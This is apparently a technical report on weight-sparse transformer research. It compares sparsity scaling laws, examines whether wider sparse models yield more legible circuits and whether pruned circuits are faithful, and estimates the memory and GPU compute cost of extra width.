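The table compares the two laws with the formula that has no ceiling. Values in italics lie outside the range of the experiments behind their columns.

| Density | Widening factor f | Frantar and colleagues, T5 | Wu and colleagues | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 2.16 |
| 1/8 | 2.8 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 2.64 |
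| 1/16 | 4 | *2.99* | 2.24 | *3.09* |
| 1/64 | 8 | *3.39* | *2.21* | *3.90* |
| 1/256 | 16 | *3.55* | *2.11* | *4.66* |
| 1/1,000 | 32 | *3.61* | *2.01* | *5.35* |

The training methods probably account for part of the gap. Frantar and colleagues start with a dense network, which allows comparison of all P positions before the selection of weights is final. This advantage is small at 50% sparsity, where the laws agree. At 87.5%, the average model size during training is 3.6 times the final size, and the multipliers clearly differ.

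The amount of training data is another likely reason. Every T5 model was trained on at least about 24 tokens per weight position, while some of Wu and colleagues' models had less than one. The two explanations are hard to separate without training the same architecture by both methods on the same text.

Where the gains appear to level off also depends on the choice of formula. Frantar and colleagues treated their slightly worse results at a density of 1/64 as a special case and chose a formula in which performance can only improve with sparsity, while Wu and colleagues chose one that allows the trend to reverse. When Wu and colleagues refitted their full law with one sparsity level left out at a time, the predicted curves varied most near the dense and very sparse ends of the range.

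Frantar and colleagues cite pruning experiments on Gopher, a family of DeepMind language models, with a maximum multiplier of 2.5 at 90% sparsity. At that sparsity, the result falls between the 2.8 given by their own law and the 2.2 given by the law of Wu and colleagues.

### What happens at one weight in a thousand

The lowest density used to fit the T5 law is about 125 times that of the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and the lowest used to fit the other law is about 60 times that. At d = 2,048, a density of 1 in 1,000 would leave an MLP neuron with an average of about two incoming weights. The runs used to fit the two laws don't show how a transformer behaves when its neurons have so few incoming weights.

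Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. When they increased the hidden dimension and kept K and the number of layers fixed, the loss continued to fall. This result weighs against a universal turning point at 4% density. But they trained small models on Python code, limited the activations as well as the weights, and did not fit a law or report multipliers.

They estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability. This gives a rough range for the multiplier. A model with a density of 1 in 1,000 has 1,000·K weight positions, so the matching dense model has about 10·K weights if the sparse model takes 100 times as much compute to run, and about K if it takes 1,000 times as much. The multiplier would then be between 1 and 10. That range includes all three extrapolations in the table, so it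 doesn't rule any of them out, and an experiment at this density needs its own dense comparison models, trained on the same data.

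## Testing whether circuits become easier to understand

When Gao and colleagues widened their transformers while keeping the number of nonzero weights (K) fixed, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. This is the main evidence that extra width makes a model easier to understand. But they measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, and widening at a fixed K leaves fewer edges between any given set of nodes even if the model is no better organized. An independent replication also found small circuits that work differently from the full model.

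### From a task to a circuit size

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by larger language models, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it closes a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In another, it continues with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable was earlier assigned a set or a string.

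For each task, the researchers look for the smallest part of the model that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the correct continuation across the examples. They shrink the model by removing nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. A layer of width d has 11d nodes, so a model with eight layers and d = 2,048 has about 180,000.

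The pruning has five steps:

1. Every node gets a trainable score between −1 and 1, and the circuit keeps the nodes with positive scores.
2. Each removed node stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The same nodes are frozen for every prompt and every token.
3. Training adjusts the scores, but not the model's weights, to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
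4. A search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15. The method also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, a step that Gao and colleagues are not sure is justified.
5. The circuit size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The reported figure is the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, so halving a large circuit counts as much as halving a small one.

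The result depends heavily on how well the pruning is tuned. Gao and colleagues run it with 256 different settings for each model and task, or 5,120 times per model. Results are usually poor with the first settings and far better by the last. A simpler method, which ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss, found much larger circuits in the same kind of model. A measured circuit size is therefore an upper bound on the smallest possible circuit, and the pruning needs the same tuning effort at every width.

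The method also penalizes nodes, but the published measure counts edges. Gao and colleagues chose to prune nodes because it is computationally simpler, though they say pruning edges directly would be ideal.

### What the count includes

The quotation-mark circuit has few enough parts to count by hand. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect double and single quotation marks, and both write to the same two residual channels. The first channel is positive after either kind of mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. (The paper's text calls these channels neurons, but its diagram shows that both neurons write to them.) The attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second.

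| Connection | Possible edges | Nonzero edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two residual channels to the two neurons | 4 | 2 |
| The two neurons to two residual channels | 4 | 4 |
| Those two channels to the head's query, key and value | 6 | 2 |
| The head's value to one output channel | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The query is constant, so it needs no edge. The count also leaves out the embedding weights that put the quotation marks into the residual stream and those that turn the last channel into a prediction.

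The nine edges describe the circuit for someone who already knows the task, but anyone starting from the components has to examine all 41 of their edges to find those nine. Gao and colleagues think this would be feasible. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The main channels of the list-nesting circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The channels of the circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 edges.

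Comparing these three circuits does not show an effect of width, because they differ in task, training and model size. According to OpenAI, the quotation-mark circuit comes from an older model with 118 million total parameters, trained by a slightly different method. The other two come from a model with 475 million, whose weights are also available on a separate OpenAI page, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. The researchers also picked the three tasks because their circuits looked simple, then spent about a day on each. No one has reported how long a person needs to understand the same behaviour at several widths, which would be the most direct measure of legibility.

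### The width sweep

Gao and colleagues trained models with five values of K and several total parameter counts, keeping the number of layers fixed. The table gives the density of each combination they used for one of their measures. Each step to the right quadruples the total parameters and roughly doubles the width.

| K | P = 7.4 million | P = 29.7 million | P = 118.8 million | P = 475.1 million |
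|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/128 | 1/512 |
| 1.9 million | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| 3.7 million | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/128 |
| 7.4 million | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 14.8 million | – | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/32 |

Widening the model at a fixed K (moving along a row) lowered the pretraining loss and the average number of edges per circuit. Lowering K at a fixed width (moving up a column) made the circuits smaller but raised the loss.

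The paper gives these results only as plots. The labels on the main plot run from 512 to 4,096 edges and from a loss of 0.9 to 1.3. A second set of plots covers losses up to 1.6 and circuits of about 1,000 to 10,000 edges, and shows the same pattern. This set also varies activation sparsity, which at first improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size and then made it worse.

OpenAI has released the models behind the main plot, so exact values should be recoverable. The release includes results from several versions of the pruning method, and the oldest aimed for a fixed number of nodes instead of a fixed loss. Mixing versions could create a difference between widths that comes from the pruning method rather than the models.

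In the best-known result from this work, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model matched for pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges. The gap was similar at every target loss they tried, including those that required very accurate circuits. But the two models differ in density as well as size, so the factor of 16 does not measure the effect of widening at a fixed number of nonzero weights.

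Models of every width have to be trained on the same number of tokens. Gao and colleagues found that more training tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. A wide model trained on more tokens would therefore look better on capability and worse on circuit size for reasons unrelated to its width.

A lower loss could also make circuits smaller indirectly. If a wide model has a task loss of 0.02 before pruning and a narrow one has 0.12, pruning to a target loss of 0.15 can raise the wide model's loss by 0.13 but the narrow one's by only 0.03. This is probably not the main explanation, because it would make loss and circuit size rise and fall together. Instead, lowering K made the loss worse and the circuits smaller, and longer training did the opposite. Measuring circuits at several target losses, alongside the unpruned task loss, would show how much this effect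 matters.

### Fewer edges by construction

The counting itself causes a more serious problem. The following argument is about the measure and does not come from an experiment.

Suppose a circuit keeps 40 residual channels and 50 neurons that read from them. There are 2,000 possible edges between them. If these nodes are as densely connected as the rest of the model, the expected number of edges is 2,000 times the density:

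| Density | Expected edges |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 500 |
| 1/16 | 125 |
| 1/64 | 31 |

Each doubling of the width cuts the count to a quarter, even though the number of nodes in the circuit stays the same. Any method that spreads K weights over more positions would have this effect, including random placement.

A circuit with 125 edges has fewer connections to trace than one with 500, and it still has to perform the task. But the argument undermines the inference that the wider model has separated its concepts better. Each of the forty channels and fifty neurons still needs its own explanation.

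The same problem affects the 16-fold comparison. In a dense model, every possible edge between two kept nodes counts. If the sparse circuits had the same nodes as the dense ones, but only one in sixteen of the possible edges were nonzero, they would be 16 times smaller by edge count.

The quotation-mark circuit suggests that chance isn't the full explanation. Nine of its 15 possible edges (60%) are nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* puts the model's density at about 1%, so 15 randomly chosen positions would contain 0.15 edges on average. These nodes are clearly in the circuit because they connect to one another. But this circuit is unusually clean, and the average circuits in the width sweep have hundreds or thousands of edges.

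Three doublings of the width lower the density 64-fold, but the labelled range of circuit sizes in the main plot is only eightfold for the whole sweep, including the changes in K. So circuits lose edges more slowly than the model's density falls. Either their nodes become better connected relative to the rest of the model, as one would hope, or wider models use more nodes for the same task, which would make their circuits harder to read. The edge counts alone cannot distinguish these cases.

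Node counts would help show whether circuits become easier to understand as models widen. If the circuits in wider models have fewer nodes and fewer edges, they are simpler. If they have fewer edges but more nodes, a person has fewer connections to follow but more parts to label. The released circuits include the masks that show which nodes remain, so anyone could count the nodes for the existing sweep without training a model.

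Models with fixed random masks are another control, because their density falls with width in the same way. If their circuits shrink as much as those of models with learned masks, the placement of the connections does not explain the shrinkage. Random-mask models will usually have a higher loss, so the comparison should use only tasks that both kinds of model can do.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no new models. If a neuron has a nonzero weights in a matrix, a channel has b, and the matrix has m in total, random rewiring would connect the two with a probability of about ab/m. Summing this over all pairs of nodes in a circuit gives the number of edges expected by chance. If useful connections stay together as the model widens while the others become sparser, the ratio of actual to expected edges should rise.

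### Other measures of legibility

Even a small circuit is hard to explain if the exact strength of each activation matters. "This neuron is active inside a string" is a complete explanation only if the neuron is either on or off. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two activation values. They replaced each node's activation with a step function, starting with the two values that harmed performance least and gradually sharpening the step during further training.

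All circuits started at a task loss of 0.15. Afterwards, the average loss in the paper's chart ranged from about 0.25 to 0.50, depending on the model. A loss of 0.25 corresponds to a 78% probability for the right answer and a loss of 0.50 to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a fixed K, wider models tended to do better, though the results were very noisy.

This result is useful support for widening because the test does not count edges. At a fixed width, however, raising K made the circuits larger while making it easier to reduce their nodes to two values. An experimenter would therefore choose a different K depending on whether they used circuit size or this test. Larger circuits may be easier to reduce because they contain more redundancy, so the errors from rounding each node partly cancel.

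A node can fail the test and still be understandable. For example, one node in the list-nesting circuit has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list. The values of some attention channels grow steadily along the text, which makes the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

Gao and colleagues also measured the kurtosis of the residual stream, which is high when a few large values stand out from many small ones. It rose with width at a fixed K and fell as K grew. They take this as evidence that weight sparsity leads to sparser activations, which seem to go along with clearer features. However, if kurtosis is calculated across the channels for each token, adding three empty channels for every existing one multiplies it by about four without changing what the model does. A fair comparison would therefore leave out channels the model never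 uses.

Nodes that serve several concepts remain a problem at every size. On more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also serve other concepts, although much less so than in dense models. In the quotation-mark circuit, only some nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data. Gao and colleagues suggest that much greater width might solve this. Their models have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into features, have up to millions. The researchers also suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, in which case extra width would not remove it.

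The largest K in the sweep is 14.8 million, so the sweep does not show whether width helps beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, where it has been hard to keep circuits easy to understand. The abstract published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still describes this as a challenge.

### Does the circuit show what the model does?

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task in the same way as the full model. Gao and colleagues test this in two ways. First, they run the circuit on its own, and it reaches the target loss. This is weak evidence, because the pruning selected nodes to reach that loss. Second, they freeze the circuit's nodes and leave the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapses. This is better evidence, because the pruning did not optimize for it, but it shows only that the nodes matter, not that they play the same part in the full model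 as in the circuit.

They borrow a stricter standard from causal scrubbing. If two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance on the task. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its value with any other value it takes during training should not affect performance either. Their circuits meet the first condition only for some tasks. Mean ablation is a weaker form of the second condition, and in early tests the full condition was much harder to satisfy.

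Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that freezing many nodes puts the model in an unnatural state, which should hurt performance far more often than it helps. That is probably true of a random set of nodes, but the argument is less reassuring when an optimizer chooses the set, because the optimizer can find the rare combinations that improve performance when frozen.

An independent replication trained sparse and dense transformers on simple English stories and compared their circuits on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked understandable.

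The replication then tested pruning on a nonsensical task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Real behaviours do seem to take fewer nodes, but a small, accurate circuit does not prove that the model contains the corresponding behaviour.

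Other circuits performed a real task, but not in the way the full model did. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name in the sentence. In the pruned version, it spread its attention evenly over all the words, which worked only because the remaining nodes responded to nothing but names. Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node was active for male names in the full model but had a negative activation for female names in the circuit.

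The clearest failure was on inputs unlike the pruning examples. In the task with two names, those examples always paired a man with a woman. A circuit can solve them by finding the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's, but only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model chose correctly on 81% of same-gender prompts. The replication repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, so they used a shortcut that the full model does not rely on.

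One cause is the normalization layer. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and normalization scales it back up, so a few nodes can affect the output much more than they did in the full model. Holding the scaling at its original values led to much larger circuits. It improved the results on same-gender prompts for the wider of two models but worsened them for the narrower one.

These results are not an exact test of Gao and colleagues' method. The replication zeroed removed nodes rather than freezing them at their averages (mean ablation), because zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism also applies to the pruning and leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand.

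Researchers who split a model's weights into simpler components have met the same problem. When a method freezes thousands of nodes at once, it can choose nodes whose effects cancel. They recommend freezing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or subsets chosen by an adversary to make the circuit fail. A circuit that works only when everything else is frozen in one particular way would fail this test. The adversary needs limits, such as having to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can exploit noise to break a faithful circuit.

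Gao and colleagues did, however, use the list-nesting circuit to predict new mistakes in the full, unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so they expected a very long nested list to dilute the signal and a stray bracket in a comment to add to it. The model did close long nested lists with one bracket too few, and a stray bracket led it to close a simple list with one too many. The long lists also confused dense models of similar ability. The correct predictions are evidence that the circuit captures part of how the full model works, though this is only one circuit, and the researchers also simplified it by hand.

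The faithfulness problem matters when comparing widths because pruning has more nodes to choose from in a wider model. Each doubling of the width multiplies the number of possible 30-node circuits by about 2³⁰, or a billion. Circuits could shrink simply because a larger search is more likely to find a small circuit that does the task by accident. Pruning every model on a few nonsense tasks would show how much this contributes. If circuits for nonsense tasks shrink with width as fast as circuits for real ones, we can learn little about the model from the smaller circuits.

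The replication included models of more than one width, but it mainly compared sparse models with dense ones and did not isolate the effect of width at a fixed K. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, bases its account of weight-sparse training on Gao and colleagues alone, so it doesn't provide a second sweep. It warns that methods that learn a mask by optimization are sensitive to random seeds and learning rates. Repeating the pruning several times for each model and reporting the spread should be standard in a width sweep.

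### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tries to describe when a single weight matters, without any pruning. It sets one weight in an MLP layer to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions to identify these places, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

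To score a function, the study removes the weight everywhere except where the function applies. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that comes back. It then does the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function does not apply, and calls the result the inverse. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so the score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new pieces of text and requires a reliably high average.

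| Model | Interpretable on one new text | Reliably interpretable on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the replication. The study's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which does not match these results. The rates for sparse models are higher, up to 20–30%, among weights with a large effect on the loss.

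Because the two story models have the same architecture, the dense one has about 50 times as many nonzero weights. Each weight in the dense model probably matters less, which makes its role harder to detect. Comparing only weights with a large effect reduces this problem, but the dense models have very few such weights.

The absolute rates also depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does. They can refer only to nearby words, so the test misses weights with a more abstract role. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back.

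The individual examples suggest that simple labels for neurons can leave out a lot of detail. A neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 incoming weights, and the 20 strongest fall into five groups, some of which suppress the neuron at verbs of thinking or punctuation marks.

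This study compared four fixed models and did not vary width at a fixed K either. But its method would suit a width sweep well. Every model in the sweep would have the same number of nonzero weights, so the share of interpretable weights would directly give their number. Unlike a score based on edge counts, this share does not rise automatically when the weights are spread over more neurons.

The study also notes that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. A width sweep should count only the nonzero weights. If 10% of these are interpretable at every width, including the zeros would raise the interpretable share of all weights from 77.5% at a density of 1/4 to 99.6% at 1/256, even though the nonzero weights are no easier to interpret.

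### Measurements for a width sweep

The example plan includes learned and random masks at three widths, so it can provide most of the missing controls. The table lists what to measure at every width and which result would indicate that widening makes the model easier to understand.

| Measurement | Result that would support widening |
|---|---|
| Nodes and edges per circuit, at several target losses | Both fall |
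| Actual edges divided by those expected from random rewiring | The ratio rises |
| Circuit size with a random mask | Shrinks less than with a learned mask |
| Circuit size on nonsense tasks | Shrinks less than on real tasks |
| Circuit behaviour on prompts unlike those used for pruning | Stays close to that of the full model |
| Share of nonzero weights with a reliable description | Rises |
| A person's predictions for new inputs, made without knowing the model's width | Become more accurate |

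Pruning the plan's 45 final models on 20 tasks, with 256 runs per task for each model, would take 230,400 runs. Starting with five tasks and one seed per configuration reduces this to 19,200, which is enough to see whether node counts and edge counts rise and fall together before testing the remaining seeds.

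## Counting the memory and compute that extra width costs

The widest network has 256 times as many weight positions as the narrowest, and software that treats a zero like any other number stores and processes all of them. Software that skipped every zero would need far less memory and compute, though still more than for the narrowest network. Training on current GPUs is much closer to the first case.

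### The bill at each width

Training with Adam stores four numbers for every weight position, namely the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 32-bit precision, each number takes 4 bytes, so each position takes 16 bytes. Each token requires about six operations per weight, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. Dense FLOPs count these operations over all P positions (6P per token), and sparse FLOPs count them over only the K nonzero weights (6K per token).

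The table covers the ladder's eight layers without embeddings, for texts of 256 tokens, the length Gao and colleagues use.

| Cost | d = 128 | d = 256 | d = 512 | d = 1,024 | d = 2,048 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam averages, dense | 25 MB | 101 MB | 403 MB | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB | 256× |
| The same, ideal sparse storage | 25 MB | 26 MB | 26 MB | 27 MB | 27 MB | 1.07× |
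| Weight multiplications per token, dense (million FLOPs) | 9.4 | 38 | 151 | 604 | 2,416 | 256× |
| The same, ideal sparse kernels | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 1× |
| Attention between tokens, per token (million FLOPs) | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 25 | 50 | 16× |
| Saved activations per token | 66 KB | 131 KB | 262 KB | 524 KB | 1,049 KB | 16× |

Ideal sparse storage grows slightly with width because recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes more bits. Real formats use more than this minimum. Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, store a row number and a column number with every weight. If each number takes 4 bytes, they would raise the total to about 38 MB at every width.

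Attention between tokens is harder to avoid. Once the weight matrices have produced queries, keys and values, the model compares each token's queries with the keys of the other tokens and averages their values. This step involves no weights, so zeros in the weights do not shorten it. At d = 2,048 it takes more than five times as much arithmetic as the nonzero weights do. Even with perfect sparse kernels, the total work per token therefore rises almost fivefold over the ladder. (A kernel that skips later tokens, which a language model may not look at anyway, halves the attention figures.)

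In the forward pass, training saves about 16d numbers per layer and token, called activations, and reuses them in the backward pass. With a batch of 16,384 tokens, they take 1.1 GB at d = 128 and 17 GB at d = 2,048, more than the weights and their training state. Processing the batch in smaller pieces reduces this memory. Also saving the attention scores would double it when the heads have 16 channels, because the number of heads grows with the width.

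At this scale, the memory use is inconvenient but manageable. The widest model takes 6.4 GB, which fits easily on one data-center GPU. Doubling the width twice more would bring it to 103 GB, more than the 80 GB of a standard H100.

### Why GPUs do not skip the zeros

An H100 can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its Tensor Cores, the circuits built for matrix multiplication, and about 60 trillion on all its other arithmetic units combined. Gao and colleagues explain that fast matrix code copies contiguous blocks of numbers into the chip's local memory and multiplies whole tiles of up to 128 × 256 numbers at once.

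A tile saves work only if all its weights are zero. At a density of 1/256, a 128 × 256 tile contains 128 nonzero weights on average, so a scattered mask leaves essentially no empty tiles. Even with 16 × 16 tiles, only about 37% would be empty.

The ordinary cores can handle weights one at a time, but they are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that they finish sooner only when the density is below 1%, although the difference in speed alone would put the threshold at about 6%. Scattered weights probably account for the gap, because the GPU has to fetch numbers from irregular places and can reuse less of what it has already loaded. On the ladder, only the widest model, at 0.4%, has a density below 1%.

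If the running time fell in proportion to density from there on, the weight multiplications would take about 100 times as long as those of a dense model with K weights running at full Tensor Core speed, and further widening would not raise that figure. This rough estimate suggests that sparse kernels could stop the multiplication time from growing with width, but would leave it far above the ideal.

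Gao and colleagues do not expect special hardware to remove the gap either. A chip that sends each weight individually to the right arithmetic circuit needs room for the wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

### The 2:4 pattern

NVIDIA's recent GPUs directly support one kind of sparsity, the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes how the GPU stores the remaining weights in packed form with small tags for their positions, then uses the tags to pick out the matching inputs. This at most doubles the speed of the multiplication.

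The pattern barely restricts a very sparse model. In a random mask with a density of 1/4, about 5% of the groups of four have too many nonzero weights. At 1/64, only about 15 in a million do. The pattern also does little harm at half density, where Frantar and colleagues measured a dense-equivalent multiplier of 1.56, compared with 1.59 without the pattern.

But a factor of two is small compared with 256. At d = 2,048 the GPU would still process 128 positions for every nonzero weight. Measured gains are often smaller still. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that 2:4 inference kernels on an A100 GPU ran 1.16 times as fast as dense ones on a small batch and about twice as fast on the largest. Gao and colleagues saw some improvement at densities between 1% and 50%, but generally less than the theoretical factor.

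During training, the backward pass uses the transpose of each weight matrix, so groups of four that run along the rows end up running along the columns, where the hardware can't use them. Either the mask has to satisfy the pattern in both directions, or the software has to prepare a second packed copy.

Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, sped up the whole pretraining run by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. They combined 2:4 weights with structured sparsity in the activations, then finished with ordinary dense training. The final model is therefore dense, so the method does not help someone who wants a sparse one.

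### What stays dense during training

Each weight matrix requires three multiplications per training step. The forward pass multiplies it by the activations, and the backward pass multiplies its transpose by the incoming gradients. Both can in principle skip the zero weights. The third computes the gradient of the weights by multiplying the activations and the incoming gradients, neither of which becomes sparse when the weights do.

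If the software calculates the weight gradient for every weight, including the zeros, the widest model needs 812 million FLOPs per token even when the other two multiplications skip every zero. This is only a threefold saving on the 2,416 million needed when all three multiplications are dense.

Training does not always need the whole gradient. Badour and colleagues calculate it only where a weight is nonzero, which is enough for a fixed mask or for random regrowth. The top-k method of Gao and colleagues can't do this so easily, because it updates all positions before picking which weights survive. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the selection or spreading it over many steps. At d = 2,048, calculating the full gradient once every 100 steps, as RigL might, would add about 8 million FLOPs per token to the 9.4 million for the nonzero weights.

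**Optimizer state.** Adam's two running averages take up half of the 6.4 GB. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important entries, at several multiples of K and with several definitions of importance. Every version that saved a reasonable amount of memory noticeably hurt training. They mention simpler optimizers, such as plain gradient descent, as another way to save memory.

Annealing takes a lot of compute because the model starts dense. When the number of weights falls linearly from P to K over the first half of training, the average density over the run is just above 25%, no matter how sparse the final model is. Even with perfect kernels, the widest model would need 65 times as many weight multiplications as the narrow dense model. Annealing over 80% of the run raises this to 103 times. The very rapid schedules that reached a similar loss could avoid most of these extra multiplications,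 so they are worth testing at larger scale.

Selecting the largest weights also takes time. Gao and colleagues found PyTorch's top-k function slow because it sorts the numbers. They got large speedups by searching instead for the threshold that leaves exactly k numbers above it. Their models also use this operation to select which activations to keep, so it runs many times in each forward pass.

They did not use sparse kernels for their main experiments because restructuring their code to do so would have slowed down research, and the optimization problems above were still unsolved.

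### Newer kernels and hardware

Badour and colleagues' software never builds a dense weight matrix in the forward or backward pass. They timed it on a consumer GPU with two tests, a single layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. In GPT-2, they made only the MLP matrices sparse.

| Density of the sparse matrices | Single layer, batch of 4 | GPT-2 training time | GPT-2 peak training memory |
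|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 497 µs | 39.9 ms | 2,032 MB |
| 10% | 484 µs | 127.2 ms | 1,498 MB |
| 5% | 255 µs | 86.1 ms | 1,421 MB |
| 1% | 64 µs | 70.7 ms | 1,366 MB |

At a density of 1%, the single layer ran almost eight times as fast as the dense one, but GPT-2 trained at little more than half the dense speed. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. With four inputs, a dense layer spends most of its time reading weights that it uses only four times each, so reading fewer weights saves a lot of time. Ordinary training uses each weight for thousands of tokens, which suits dense multiplication.

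None of these studies reports training speeds at 0.1% density. Extrapolating linearly from the last two rows gives about 21 µs for the single layer, or 24 times the dense speed. For GPT-2 it gives 67 ms, which is still slower than dense training because fixed overheads and the layers that stayed dense take most of the time. Lowering the density alone would not make a model of this size train faster than a dense one, though it might for models with much larger matrices.

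GPT-2's memory use fell by only a third because most of the model stayed dense. The saving looks somewhat larger at inference, where GPT-2 at 1% density needed 579 MB instead of 1,017 MB, but it took about 1.35 times as long per token.

Specialized hardware does better at moderate sparsity. Thangarasa and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip company Cerebras, widened a GPT-3 model while keeping its sparse FLOPs constant and timed it on the company's CS-2 system. With perfect support for sparsity, training time would have stayed the same, and it barely changed at densities down to 1/4. At a density of 1/10, where the model is about 3.2 times as wide, training took 2.82 times as long as for the dense model, compared with about 10 times when the system multiplied the zeros. The widest model on the ladder is about 25 times sparser than that, so these timings are weak evidence of how it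 would perform.

Some kernels with impressive sparsity figures exploit sparse activations rather than sparse weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), for example, speeds up models in which more than 99% of the MLP activations are zero but the weights are dense. Other kernels require the nonzero weights to come in blocks, which would give neighbouring neurons the same inputs and remove much of the freedom to place connections individually.

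### What the 100- to 1,000-fold estimate compares

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal capability, but they do not show a calculation. They do not hold K or the width constant in this comparison, and the estimate does not measure the extra compute needed to double the width.

Multiplying by zeros could account for much of this range. At a density of 1/256, dividing the 256-fold increase in compute by the extrapolated dense-equivalent multipliers of two to five gives roughly 50–120. At a density of 1/1,000, the same calculation gives about 190–500. Dead neurons, slow top-k operations and an inefficient search for the mask could account for the rest.

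Part of the gap could therefore be closed if more neurons survived training or if kernels skipped some zeros. But by this estimate, weight-sparse training is not an efficient way to build capable models on today's GPUs. Gao and colleagues conclude that training frontier models this way is infeasible, and suggest building interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3 instead.

### Does widening win at equal compute?

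A narrow dense model uses less compute per token than a wide sparse one, so it can train on more text with the same compute. Which model does better depends on how much the dense model still gains from the extra text, and on whether multiplications by zero weights are counted as compute.

The table compares the resources a sparse model needs with those needed by a dense model with K weights trained on the same number of tokens. For the pruning schedule of Frantar and colleagues, the sparse FLOP count is the ratio of average to final model size, calculated as before. The dense FLOP count is 1/(1 − S), because every weight position uses the same amount of compute throughout training.

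| Sparsity S | Cost in sparse FLOPs | Cost in dense FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4× | 2× |
| 75% | 2.1× | 4× |
| 87.5% | 3.6× | 8× |
| 99.6% (1/256 density) | 97× | 256× |

Perfect kernels help little when a very sparse model is dense early in training, as the last row shows. A model trained with SET stays sparse throughout, so its sparse FLOPs would be 1× at every width.

Given these costs, Frantar and colleagues use their scaling law to find the best sparsity for a fixed K and compute budget. The best sparsity depends on how long training lasts relative to the compute-optimal (or "Chinchilla") point, where a dense model gets the lowest loss for its compute. A common estimate of this point is about 20 tokens per weight. The table shows how far past it training must go before 50% sparsity becomes best.

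| How the cost is counted | Vision transformers | T5 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse FLOPs | Less than 2× | Less than 3× |
| Dense FLOPs | About 5× | About 70× |

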